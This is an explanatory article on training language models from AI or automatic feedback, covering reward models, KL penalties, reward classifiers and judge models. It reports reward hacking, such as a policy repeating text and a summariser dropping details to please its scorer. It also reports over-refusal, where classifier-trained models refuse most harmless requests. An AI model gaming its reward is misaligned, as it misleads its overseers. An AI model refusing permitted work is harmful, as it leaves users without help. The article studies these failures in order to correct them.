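# Training language models on AI or automatic feedback: reward classifiers, the KL penalty and the comparison with human feedback

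## What does it mean to train a language model from feedback?

A language model is a program that takes text and gives each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) a probability. Developers first train it to predict the next token on a large body of text, a stage called pretraining. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it often fails to do what a user wants. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a pretrained model that responds to "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?", extending the pattern instead of answering.

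Training from feedback comes after pretraining. The model writes replies, a person or a machine judges them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that replies like the better ones become more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the judgements come from people. Feedback is automatic when no person judges the reply, and the signal may then come from a second language model, a classifier or an ordinary program.

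### The model as a policy

In reinforcement learning, an agent in some state takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that gives each action a probability in each state. A language model can fit this scheme in two ways. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) treats each new token as an action and all the tokens so far as the state. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians that shares Lambert's title, describes a coarser view in which the prompt is the state and the whole reply is one action.

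The two views describe the same policy, because the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A three-token reply whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, each given what came before, has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18. Below, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy π gives to reply y after prompt x. The coarse view suits feedback because a judge normally looks at a finished reply, and the reward comes once, at the end. It also makes the problem simpler than most in reinforcement learning. As Lambert notes, a reply in the standard setup does not determine the next prompt, so there is no long chain of consequences to plan for.

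Developers could skip reinforcement learning and have people write good replies for the model to imitate. This is called supervised fine-tuning, and it applies the same next-token training as before to a collection of prompts paired with good replies. Nearly every recipe begins with it. Liu and colleagues note that good demonstrations are slow and expensive to write, that a fixed set of them does not follow changes in what users want, and that qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely come down to a single correct reply. People also find it much easier to say which of two replies is better than to write an ideal one. Lambert points out that imitation also gives the model no information about what to avoid.

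Next-token training can't directly use a judgement on a finished reply, because it needs a target text, and a score of 7 out of 10 doesn't show which words should have been different. Developers also can't simply calculate how a small change in the model's probabilities would change the score, because the score depends on discrete words chosen using those probabilities. Reinforcement learning can optimise goals that apply to a whole sequence and are not easily differentiable, which *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) describes as a key advantage of the method. The model samples replies, each reply gets a score, and the algorithm raises the probability of the tokens in replies that did better than expected and lowers it for the rest.

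### The three stages of RLHF

Most later work copies or modifies the method that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into a family of models called InstructGPT, using the judgements of a team of about 40 contractors.

1. Supervised fine-tuning. The contractors wrote demonstrations of good replies, and GPT-3 trained on them. This dataset held about 13,000 prompts.
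2. Reward modelling. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine replies from best to worst. Every ranking yields a preference label for each pair of replies in it, so one prompt gives between 6 and 36 labels. On these labels the team trained a reward model: a language model whose last layer they had replaced with one that outputs a single number, the score of a reply.
3. Reinforcement learning. On about 31,000 prompts with no human labels at all, the policy wrote replies, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) updated the policy. A KL penalty held the policy near the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from the first stage.

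The contractors preferred replies from the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They also preferred replies from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the full-sized GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger.

### From comparisons to a score

Stage two has to turn comparisons into numbers. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports that people in early experiments struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores directly, and that comparisons were almost as useful as such scores in synthetic tests.

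The bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a piece of statistics from 1952. It gives every item a positive strength, and the chance that a judge prefers item i to item j is i's share of their combined strength, p_i / (p_i + p_j). If each strength is written as e raised to a score r, the chance depends only on the gap between the scores. For a prompt x, a preferred reply y_w and a rejected reply y_l:

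P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model gives the preferred reply a score of 2 and the other a score of 1. The strengths are e² ≈ 7.39 and e¹ ≈ 2.72, and 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) ≈ 0.73. A gap of 1 therefore means a 73% chance that the judge prefers the higher-scoring reply.

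Training adjusts the reward model so that the preferences people actually recorded come out as probable as possible. For each pair it minimises the loss

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Fitting the score is a classification task. The input is a pair of replies, the class is which reply the judge picked, and the loss is the usual one for a classifier that outputs probabilities. Liu and colleagues show that if the score is a weighted sum of features of the text, fitting it is logistic regression on the difference between the two replies' features.

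| Score gap (preferred minus rejected) | Predicted chance of the recorded preference | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 |

The size of the gradient each pair contributes to the scores is one minus the chance the model gave to the correct ranking. It is 0.73 for a pair the model ranks wrongly by 1 point and about 0.05 for a pair it ranks correctly by 3, so training concentrates on mistakes and close calls.

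This loss depends only on the difference between two replies' scores, so scores of 102 and 101 fit the data as well as 2 and 1. Because judges compare replies to the same prompt, even adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt would not change the fit. A score of 2 therefore means nothing on its own. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged 0.

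The model also allows for disagreement between judges, which is common. Two independent judges comparing responses whose rewards differ by 1 would agree only about 61% of the time. They would both pick the favourite with probability 0.53 and both pick the other with probability 0.07. Ouyang and colleagues measured agreement of about 73% among the contractors who produced their training data. When they split those contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four of them, the models correctly predicted the fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the groups they had trained on. A reward model with 70% accuracy may therefore be close to the highest accuracy the labels allow.

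### Measuring how far the policy has moved

Reinforcement learning changes the policy, and much of the later argument turns on how much. The standard measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For one prompt x it is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

where π_ref is the reference model and the sum runs over all possible replies. In words: take a reply that the policy might write, ask how many times more probable it is under the policy than under the reference model, take the logarithm, and average over the policy's replies. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Two identical models have a divergence of 0, and any difference makes it positive.

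Suppose a prompt has only two possible replies, yes and no. The reference model gives each a probability of 50%, and after training the policy gives yes 90% and no 10%. The KL divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats. Swapping the two models gives 0.51 nats, so KL divergence is not a true distance, though people often call it one. The direction used here gives the largest penalties when the policy favours replies that are rare under the reference model. If the reference model gave yes only 1% and the policy gave it 50%, the divergence would be 1.61 nats.

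Nobody can sum over every possible reply to a real prompt, so the trainer samples replies from the policy, adds up the log-ratios of each reply's tokens and averages the totals. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a divergence of 8 nats on continuations of 24 tokens. At that divergence, a typical continuation was about e⁸, or roughly 3,000, times more probable under the trained policy than under the reference, which is equivalent to a factor of about 1.4 per token.

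### Where a machine can replace the person

Even in RLHF, a reward model rather than a person scores each reply during training. For their style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues collected 5,000 human comparisons to train the reward model, which then scored two million replies. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) also point out in *Constitutional AI* that the reward in RLHF already comes from a network, which they count as a step towards AI supervision. Human and automatic feedback differ in where the labels used to train that network come from, or whether there are labels at all. A machine can replace people at four points in the process.

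Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) usually means replacing the contractors' rankings with preference labels from a judge model, which is a language model prompted to compare or score replies. The judge reads two replies and picks the better one, and the rest of the pipeline stays the same. Some labels can still come from people. Bai and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, used a judge with a short list of written principles for harmlessness labels, kept human labels for helpfulness, and trained a single reward model on both.

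**A judge model scores replies directly.** This method doesn't train a reward model. In direct RLAIF, as Lee and colleagues call their version, the judge rates each new reply from 1 to 10 during training, and the rating, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, is the reward. They wanted to avoid the problem of a reward model becoming outdated. A reward model learns from replies that the policy wrote at the start, and as the policy changes, its replies look less and less like those. Direct scoring requires running a full language model on every reply, so the team chose a small judge to reduce the computation. Lambert describes a newer form in which the judge works through a rubric, a checklist for one particular prompt. In one example, the prompt asks for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibit, and the first item on the checklist is that the reply contains exactly five.

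**An existing classifier supplies the reward.** A reward classifier sorts single texts into classes and needs no comparisons between texts. Ziegler and colleagues trained one on Amazon reviews to tell positive from negative, then rewarded their policy with the classifier's log odds that a text was positive. A text with a 90% probability of being positive earns log(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2, and one with a 50% probability earns 0. This reward still depends indirectly on people, because the classifier learned from reviews that shoppers wrote for other purposes.

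The feedback can come from a program that checks the answer. In Lambert's example, a prompt asks for the sum of all primes below 20. A short script extracts the final number from the reply and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs the model's function on test cases with known results. These verifiable rewards require no opinion about quality, but they can't be used where quality is a matter of judgment, such as whether an explanation of opportunity cost is clear.

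Developers often combine these sources of feedback. Lambert reports that the last training stage of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, used verifiable rewards on reasoning problems alongside reward models for general preferences.

### A short chronology

The parts of the method are older than chatbots. In 2016 Jaques and colleagues improved generated melodies and molecules using KL control, which maximises a reward while keeping the network close to a fixed copy of its pretrained version. In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues combined the KL penalty with both classifier rewards and human-trained reward models on GPT-2. InstructGPT followed in March 2022 and Constitutional AI in December of that year. Lee and colleagues released the first version of their direct comparison of human and AI labels in 2023. By Lambert's account, AI feedback has since become a default method for training after pretraining,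 and verifiable rewards spread across the industry after OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1.

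## How can a classifier's score replace human preference labels?

Plenty of labelled examples already exist for some properties of text. Shoppers give star ratings with their reviews, and public datasets contain comments labelled as toxic or harmless and sentences labelled as formal or informal. A developer who wants a model to write more cheerfully or less offensively can train a classifier on data like this without asking anyone to compare two replies.

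The developer trains the classifier on individual texts labeled by class, then freezes it. During reinforcement learning, the policy generates a reply, the classifier processes it (sometimes together with the prompt), and one number from the classifier's output becomes the reward at the end of the reply. The rest of the training, including the KL penalty, is the same as with a reward model trained on human preferences.

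A reward model's zero is arbitrary, but a classifier's output can be interpreted on its own, because training minimises −log p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to a text's correct class. If the two classes were equally common in training, an output of 0.5 means that the text looks no more like one than the other. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that used both kinds of scorer. The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of replies that another DeepSeek model had compared, and the safety model learned from 106,000 prompts with replies labelled safe or unsafe.

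The term "classifier-based" has no settled meaning. Zhang, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal*, apply it to reward models trained on preference labels, so the term alone doesn't show which kind of scorer it refers to.

### Probability or log odds?

A two-class classifier computes a raw number z and converts it into a probability, p = σ(z), so z is the log odds, log(p / (1 − p)). A developer can use p, its logarithm or the log odds as the reward. All three rank texts in the same order, but the differences in reward between texts vary greatly, and these differences determine where the policy has most to gain.

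| Probability | Log of the probability | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −6.91 | −6.91 |
| 0.01 | −4.61 | −4.60 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.11 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | −0.01 | 4.60 |
| 0.999 | −0.001 | 6.91 |

Raising the classifier's probability from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3 to the log odds, and raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 2.2. A policy trained on log odds therefore gains about as much from making a very positive text even more positive as from making a neutral text positive. If the reward is the probability itself, the policy has almost nothing to gain beyond 0.99. The logarithm of the probability is steep for bad texts and flat for good ones, so it penalises clear failures without rewarding extremes.

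These gaps affect how often the policy generates each text. Under a KL penalty with a beta of 1, the ideal policy gives each reply a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model times e raised to the reward. If two replies are equally likely under the reference model and the classifier scores them 0.99 and 0.999, the ideal policy generates the second about 1% more often than the first when the reward is the classifier's probability, and about ten times as often when the reward is the log odds.

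Using log odds as the reward helps when the policy starts far from the target. If nearly all its texts score about 0.001, an improvement to 0.01 adds 2.3 to the log odds but only 0.009 to the probability, a difference that random variation can easily hide. However, log odds also give a large reward for moving from 0.99 to 0.999. Few labelled texts bear on that difference, so training the policy to achieve it probably optimises for quirks of the classifier.

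De Langis, Koo and Kang (2024) make a direct comparison in *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to continue the opening words of tweets, film reviews and Wikipedia articles in a negative and informal style. The reward combined the outputs of a sentiment classifier and a formality classifier. Before training, 34% of the model's texts were both negative and informal. The last column gives perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model. High values suggest unnatural writing.

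| Reward from each classifier | Texts with both styles | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 38.5% | 77 |
| Raw score for the target class | 52.7% | 99 |
| +1 if the probability is at least 0.5, otherwise −1 | 56.8% | 32 |

The raw score differs slightly from the log odds, which in a two-class classifier of this type are the difference between the two classes' raw scores, but it also has no upper limit. It gave much better control than the probability but produced the least natural text. With a badly chosen KL coefficient, it also often led to reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score by exploiting flaws in the reward, here by repeating itself. The crude yes-or-no reward gave better control and more natural text than the raw score. One likely reason, which de Langis and colleagues also suggest, is that a policy with two summed rewards can get stuck improving only the easier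 style.

The percentages call for some caution because the classifiers that supplied the reward were also used to measure success. They show how well the policy optimised each reward, not how negative or informal a person would find the text.

### The sentiment experiment

Ziegler and colleagues trained a small six-layer classifier on equal numbers of positive and negative Amazon reviews and used its log odds as the reward. GPT-2, after further training on a corpus of books, received 32 to 64 tokens of a story and wrote the next 24. A KL penalty kept the continuations coherent. The researchers also had people judge the results.

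The first test replaced people with a simulated labeller that always picked the continuation with the highest classifier score. The team trained a reward model on these choices, then trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 against it and compared the result with a run that used the classifier's score directly. With 20,000 to 60,000 simulated comparisons, the run that used the reward model reached nearly the same classifier score as the direct run. A reward model can thus recover a hidden scoring rule from choices alone, at least when the labeller is perfectly consistent.

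Human judges often disagree. When the project's labellers picked the most positive of four continuations, two of them chose the same one only 38% of the time, compared with 25% for random picks. The researchers agreed with each other 62% of the time when they labelled a sample themselves.

Yet training on these noisy labels worked better than training on the classifier in the second test. The team trained one 774-million-parameter policy on a reward model built from 5,000 human comparisons, and another on the review classifier. For each of 1,024 story excerpts, three labellers judged four continuations, two from each policy, shown in random order. The majority preferred the policy trained on human comparisons in 77% of the excerpts. More human data made no clear difference, as a policy trained on 20,000 comparisons beat the one trained on 5,000 in only 52% of excerpts.

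The experiment doesn't isolate why the classifier lost so clearly. Judging from the set-up, the most obvious possible cause is the change of genre from product reviews to stories. A reviewer praises or condemns a product in the first person, while the mood of a story depends on what happens to its characters. A reunion at a railway station can be a happy scene without the words of praise typical of a five-star review.

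The labellers also used a broader definition. They were instructed to consider the moods of the characters and the narrator, as well as the mood implied by events and descriptions. They also had to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content as strongly negative, however cheerful its tone, which a classifier could not have learned to do from star ratings.

Two features of the test probably widened the gap. First, the reward model started from the 774-million-parameter GPT-2, which had already learned a lot about language, so the 77% reflects a difference in networks as well as labels. Second, the final judges and the people who supplied the training comparisons came from the same pool of workers. Ziegler and colleagues call this kind of evaluation "perilous" because a policy can score well by fitting the quirks of the labelling process.

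The result is good evidence that this off-the-shelf classifier missed much of what these labellers wanted, but weaker evidence against reward classifiers in general. The experiment didn't test a classifier built on GPT-2 and trained on labelled story passages, which might have closed much of the gap.

### Rewarding summaries that follow from the source

Classifiers do better when the property they measure is close to the actual goal. One such property is textual entailment, which holds when one text follows from another. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) rewarded a summarisation model with an existing entailment classifier's log-probability that the summary followed from the article.

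The main dataset was XSum, a set of BBC news articles in which the opening sentence serves as the reference summary. That sentence often contains facts that the rest of the article doesn't repeat, and human raters judged only 23.6% of the original summaries to be fully supported by the rest of the article. A model that imitates these summaries therefore learns to add unsupported details, and training it on more summaries of the same kind would not have fixed this.

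The raters assessed summaries of 100 articles, with three raters per summary, and had to answer "no" if they found even a slight fault. The figures below are for the 11-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning, which used the weaker of two KL penalties.

| Share of summaries | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the article, according to the classifier | 63.9% | 94.7% |
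| Supported by the article, according to people | 27.3% | 56.6% |
| Salient, according to people | 61.6% | 78.0% |
| Concise, according to people | 35.0% | 61.0% |

This large gain came without any preference labels for summaries. Using the classifier as a reward also worked much better than using it to filter the training data. When the team removed the training summaries that failed the entailment check and repeated ordinary supervised training, people judged 31.3% of the resulting summaries to be supported.

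The classifier greatly overestimates how many summaries are supported by their articles. Roit and colleagues examined 39 summaries that most raters had rejected and found that 28 contained a small invented detail, such as a name, number or job title. One summary described Kevin O'Malley as the Irish ambassador. He had held such a post, but the article didn't mention it. The classifier had passed most of these summaries, and reinforcement learning can't remove errors that its reward doesn't detect.

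The policy also learned to leave out details, which gives a summary fewer chances to be wrong. Of 60 cases where the classifier's verdict on a summary changed during training, 27 involved dropping a detail, such as a time or place. This was mostly harmless for the large model, and raters preferred the shorter summaries. But the smallest model, with 220 million parameters, dropped so much that its summaries were half as long as the originals.

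Roit and colleagues also used Reddit posts to compare their method with an earlier summarisation model trained on human preferences. Their model scored 99.4% on the entailment classifier used to train it, and the earlier model scored 94.6%. The gap was smaller on a separate consistency measure based on question answering, 77.6 against 74.2. No people compared the two models' summaries, so the results are evidence about factual consistency but don't show which summaries readers would choose.

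### Safety classifiers

Toxicity and other kinds of harm seem well suited to a classifier, since companies already run moderation systems that score text for them. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used one of these systems as a reward for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The system gives a harm score between 0 and 1 for each of several categories, such as hate or violence. A reply earned a reward of 1 if its highest score was below 0.1, and otherwise 1 minus that score. Because the reward is flat below 0.1, making an already harmless reply blander does not increase it.

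Even so, when the team trained only on harmful prompts, the reward quickly reached its maximum, the replies became much shorter, and the model began refusing harmless requests too. A moderation score measures only whether a reply is harmful, so a model asked how to make a Molotov cocktail can get the maximum score by refusing, leaving the reply blank or remarking that cocktails are sweet.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) puts numbers on this failure. Qwen3Guard is a safety classifier that labels text as safe, unsafe or controversial. Its developers used it to train Qwen3-4B, a small chat model, with a reward of 1 if the classifier labelled both the reasoning and the reply safe, and 0 otherwise. They then tried a second reward that started from a separate model's helpfulness score, allowed no refusal to earn more than −5, and allowed no unsafe reply to earn more than −10. To avoid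 grading the model with its own reward, they measured safety with a different classifier, WildGuard, and with a large judge model. These results are for the mode without written reasoning:

| Reward | Safe, by WildGuard | Safe, by the judge model | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 64.7% | 47.5% | 12.9% |
| Safety classifier only | 100% | 99.7% | 96.6% |
| Safety, helpfulness and a refusal penalty | 98.1% | 86.5% | 5.3% |

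The model trained only on the classifier's score did almost perfectly on that score but was useless as an assistant. Its results on standard mathematics and coding tests barely changed. The combined reward solved the refusal problem, but the two checkers' safety scores for the resulting model differed by nearly 12 points.

Kim and colleagues used a similar remedy. They mixed harmless prompts into the training and scored the replies to those prompts with a general reward model trained on preferences, so the classifier replaced preference labels only for the other prompts.

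Work from 2026 still follows this pattern. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) uses Qwen3Guard for two of the five parts of its reward, one for safety and one for complying with sensitive requests. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) scored answers to harmful prompts with a moderation system. Safety levelled off early in training, and unnecessary refusals were the harder problem.

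Some developers have instead changed which replies they reward. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a reward that penalises unsafe replies according to their severity and otherwise favours helpfulness, whereas the earlier method rewarded correct refusals. But a more flexible scorer doesn't necessarily remove the trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes safety training with a judge model that considers context. During reinforcement learning, refusal of harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms and compliance with harmless ones fell by 10.5%. A later training stage recovered most of the lost compliance but lost about half of the gain in refusals.

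### When a classifier is enough

A classifier can replace preference labels when the developer wants one narrow property with a stable meaning and has good labels for the kind of text the policy will write. Entailment nearly meets these conditions. Safety has a less stable meaning because datasets define it differently, so a developer who trains a policy on a safety classifier also adopts that classifier's definition of harm. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard reached an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 80.2 when controversial prompts counted as safe and 67.9 when they counted as unsafe. On the Aegis dataset, counting them as unsafe instead raised the score from 75.3 to 90.9.

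Label quality also varies between classifiers. The ones that de Langis and colleagues trained had F1 scores of 0.90 for sentiment and for formality, but only 0.53 for emotion, which has seven classes. A policy trained on the emotion classifier would often receive rewards for text that doesn't express the target emotion. Genre also affects the policy, as two of their two-style models hit their target styles much less often when the prompt came from Wikipedia.

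A broad quality such as good writing or helpfulness doesn't correspond to a single class that a classifier can label. Adding more classifiers helps only if someone decides how to weigh them, and that decision is a judgement about which replies are better. Preference labels capture such judgements without anyone having to spell them out, though a reward model trained on them also has flaws. In the second reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1, Guo and colleagues used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

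## How does a language model act as the judge?

A judge model can score a property from a written description alone, without the labelled examples a classifier needs for each property. Developers write the prompt so that the judge's next token is the verdict, then read the probability of each possible verdict.

### A principle and a multiple-choice question

Bai and colleagues set out the basic procedure in December 2022. Each of their harmlessness labels took four steps.

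1. The model that was about to start reinforcement learning wrote two replies to a prompt designed to provoke a harmful answer.
2. The team drew one of 16 written principles at random. One of them asks for the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".
3. The judge, typically a pretrained model, received the conversation, the principle and the two replies, marked (A) and (B). The prompt began with a few solved examples and ended with "The answer is:".
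4. The team took the probabilities that the judge gave to (A) and (B) and rescaled them to add up to 1. Probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15, for example, become 0.75 and 0.25.

The result is a soft label, which records how strongly the judge preferred one reply. A hard label would record only that A won.

The team used the judge to label one pair of responses for each of 182,831 prompts and added 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so the judge supplied 57% of the reward model's training data. People influenced the judge's labels mainly by writing the principles and the solved examples. Bai and colleagues say they chose the principles ad hoc. They found that drawing a new principle for each pair gave a more robust reward model than using the same one throughout.

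"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" first tested whether language models could judge replies, using 438 pairs that covered helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Larger judges were more accurate, and they did better still when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. The trend suggested that judges with more than 52 billion parameters would match reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

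### Soft, hard and clamped labels

A reward model can learn from soft labels with a small change to its loss. If the judge gives reply A the probability q, and Δ is A's score minus B's, the loss is

−q · log σ(Δ) − (1 − q) · log σ(−Δ)

When q = 1, this is the usual loss for human preference labels. For q between 0 and 1, the loss is lowest when σ(Δ) = q, so the score gap Δ is log(q / (1 − q)).

| Label for reply A | Score gap with the lowest loss |
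|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 80% | 1.39 |
| 99% | 4.60 |
| 100% (hard label) | None: a wider gap always lowers the loss |

Training on a hard label pushes the two scores apart without limit, even if the judge barely preferred A. Bai and colleagues got much better results with soft labels. They suspect this was because the judge's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that answers it gave a 70% probability were right about 70% of the time.

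The judge loses this calibration when it writes out its reasoning first. The reasoning usually ends by naming the better reply, so the judge then gives that letter a probability near 1, even when the two replies are close in quality. Bai and colleagues therefore clamped the probabilities, moving any value outside a set range to the nearest end of it. A range of 20–80% helped slightly and 40–60% helped more. Because the raw values were nearly all close to 0 or 1, almost every label in the narrower range must have been exactly 40% or 60%. Such a label still shows which reply won, but it sets a target score gap of only 0.41. Without the clamp, the trained policy wrote more extreme replies. The evidence is informal, since Bai and colleagues describe the improvements as qualitative.

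### Asking in both orders

Lee and colleagues examined the labelling step more closely in 2023, using Google's PaLM 2 models as judges. Their prompt had up to four parts: instructions, optional solved examples, the text with two candidate replies, and an ending such as "Preferred Summary=", after which the next token should be "1" or "2". A softmax turns the log-probabilities of these two tokens into a soft label, the same rescaling Bai and colleagues applied to (A) and (B). To get written reasoning, the team first asked the judge for an explanation, then pasted it into the prompt and asked for the verdict.

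The wording of the prompt made a modest difference. For summaries, the judge's agreement with human labels rose from 76.1% to 78.0% when the prompt defined qualities such as accuracy and coverage and asked for an explanation. Adding solved examples to the summary prompt did not help, and adding eight cut agreement to 69.8%. Averaging over 16 explanations, sampled with some randomness, also lowered agreement, to between 72.8% and 76.2%. Bai and colleagues had found a small gain from averaging over five, so the effect seems to depend on the judge or the task.

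A larger problem was position bias, a tendency to favour whichever reply comes first or second. Lee and colleagues showed the judge every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and averaged the two results. Suppose the judge gives summary A a preference of 80% when A comes first and 35% when it comes second. The judge picked the first summary both times, and the averaged label is only 57.5% for A. If A gets 80% and then 75%, the label is 77.5%. Averaging moves labels that depend on order towards 50% and barely changes the consistent ones.

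| Judge | Same position picked in both orders | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L (largest) | 18% | 78.0% |
| PaLM 2 S | 21% | 73.8% |
| PaLM 2 XS (smallest) | 56% | 62.7% |

A judge that answered at random would pick the same position both times in half of all pairs, so the smallest model did slightly worse than chance. No single correction can fix the bias, because its direction varied between models. When the largest model picked the same position both times, it chose the first summary 94% of the time, while the two smaller models chose the second 91% and 99% of the time. Asking twice doubles the cost, but the labels were still cheap. Lee and colleagues estimated about 6 cents per pair at GPT-4's 2023 prices, compared with 67 cents for a human label.

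### Position bias in newer judges

These results come from models that are now several generations old. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, including frontier models available in April 2026. For 16 of them, it measured how often the verdict changed with the order of the answers. The median was 9% on MT-Bench, which consists of chatbot replies with expert preference labels, and 17% on JudgeBench, which has harder questions with objectively correct answers. The team switched off built-in reasoning in the models that have it, so the figures may not hold for judges that reason first.

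Small models can be very inconsistent judges. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports contradictory verdicts on 76.2% of pairs for Llama 3 8B, 44.4% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

The rate also depends on the texts. In tests by Norman and colleagues, GPT-4o mini changed its verdict on 12.7% of pairs on MT-Bench and 38.0% on JudgeBench. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that it picked the same position in both orders 78.7% of the time on one set of long texts. On MT-Bench, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first reply at a rate only about 4 percentage points away from an even split. On a summarisation dataset, however, *BayesJudge* (2026) counted 908 pairs in which order affected this model's verdict. The model chose the second text both times in 794 of them and the first text both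 times in one. A developer therefore has to measure position bias on the kind of text that the policy will write.

Repeating a question with the answers in the same order doesn't expose position bias. When Norman and colleagues repeated their questions, Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 out of 1 for giving the same verdicts, yet it had the strongest position bias of all 21 judges.

Position bias can affect even a judge that can see the difference between the two texts. In *Tampered ML* (2026), judges had to choose between a machine-learning research design and a copy with a planted flaw. They often chose correctly in one order but not in the other. A second model checked the explanations for the correct choices and found that 92.0% of Claude Opus 4.6's identified the planted flaw, so most of its correct choices were not lucky guesses. Several models were also less confident when the sound design came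 second, even when they chose correctly in both orders.

### How often judges agree with people

Lee and colleagues' best judge agreed with the human labeller on 78.0% of summary pairs. They compared this with the 73–77% agreement between people that earlier work had found on the same dataset. The comparison favours the judge because the team tested it only on pairs where the human labeller was confident, which are presumably easier. On dialogue, where the team didn't filter the pairs this way, the best prompts reached 69.1% agreement for helpfulness and 72.1% for harmlessness.

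Judges from 2024 to 2026 agree with the expert labels on MT-Bench between 79% and 85% of the time, leaving out pairs that the experts called a tie. The range is surprisingly narrow for models of such different ability. It widens greatly on JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is correct:

| Judge | MT-Bench (preferences) | JudgeBench (correctness) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% |
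| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 96.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 66.4% |

A likely explanation is that people disagree about preferences, which limits how well any judge can match them. High agreement with people on everyday chatbot replies is therefore weak evidence that a judge can recognise a correct solution to a hard problem.

Norman and colleagues argue that raw agreement overstates a judge's ability because some agreement happens by chance. They prefer Cohen's kappa, (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e). Here p_o is how often the judge and the experts actually agree, and p_e is how often they would agree by luck alone. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The kappas on MT-Bench run from only 0.38 to 0.51. Chance can't account for the whole drop, because 85% agreement with a chance level of one third would give a kappa of 0.78. The low values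 probably come largely from ties, which the raw percentages leave out. Judges rarely match people on which pairs are equally good, and this seems to lower kappa more than picking the wrong winner does.

### Scoring one reply at a time

In direct scoring, the judge rates a single reply, so the order of replies can't affect the score. Lee and colleagues' prompt describes the judge as an expert rater and defines 1 as awful and 10 as perfect. They take the judge's probability for each score, rescale the ten probabilities to add up to 1, and compute the weighted mean, s = Σ i · P(i). The reward is 2(s − 1)/9 − 1.

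Here is how it works for two invented replies:

| | P(6) | P(7) | P(8) | P(9) | Weighted mean | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reply | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 7.7 | 0.49 |
| Second reply | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 8.0 | 0.56 |

The most probable score is 8 for both replies, so using it as the reward would give the policy no information about which was better. The weighted mean separates them because it also reflects the judge's uncertainty.

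The other remedy for an outdated reward model is to collect new labels and retrain it periodically, which Lee and colleagues considered too slow. A prompted judge doesn't go out of date in this way, but it can still misjudge unusual text, and a policy can learn to exploit a fixed judge as it can a fixed reward model.

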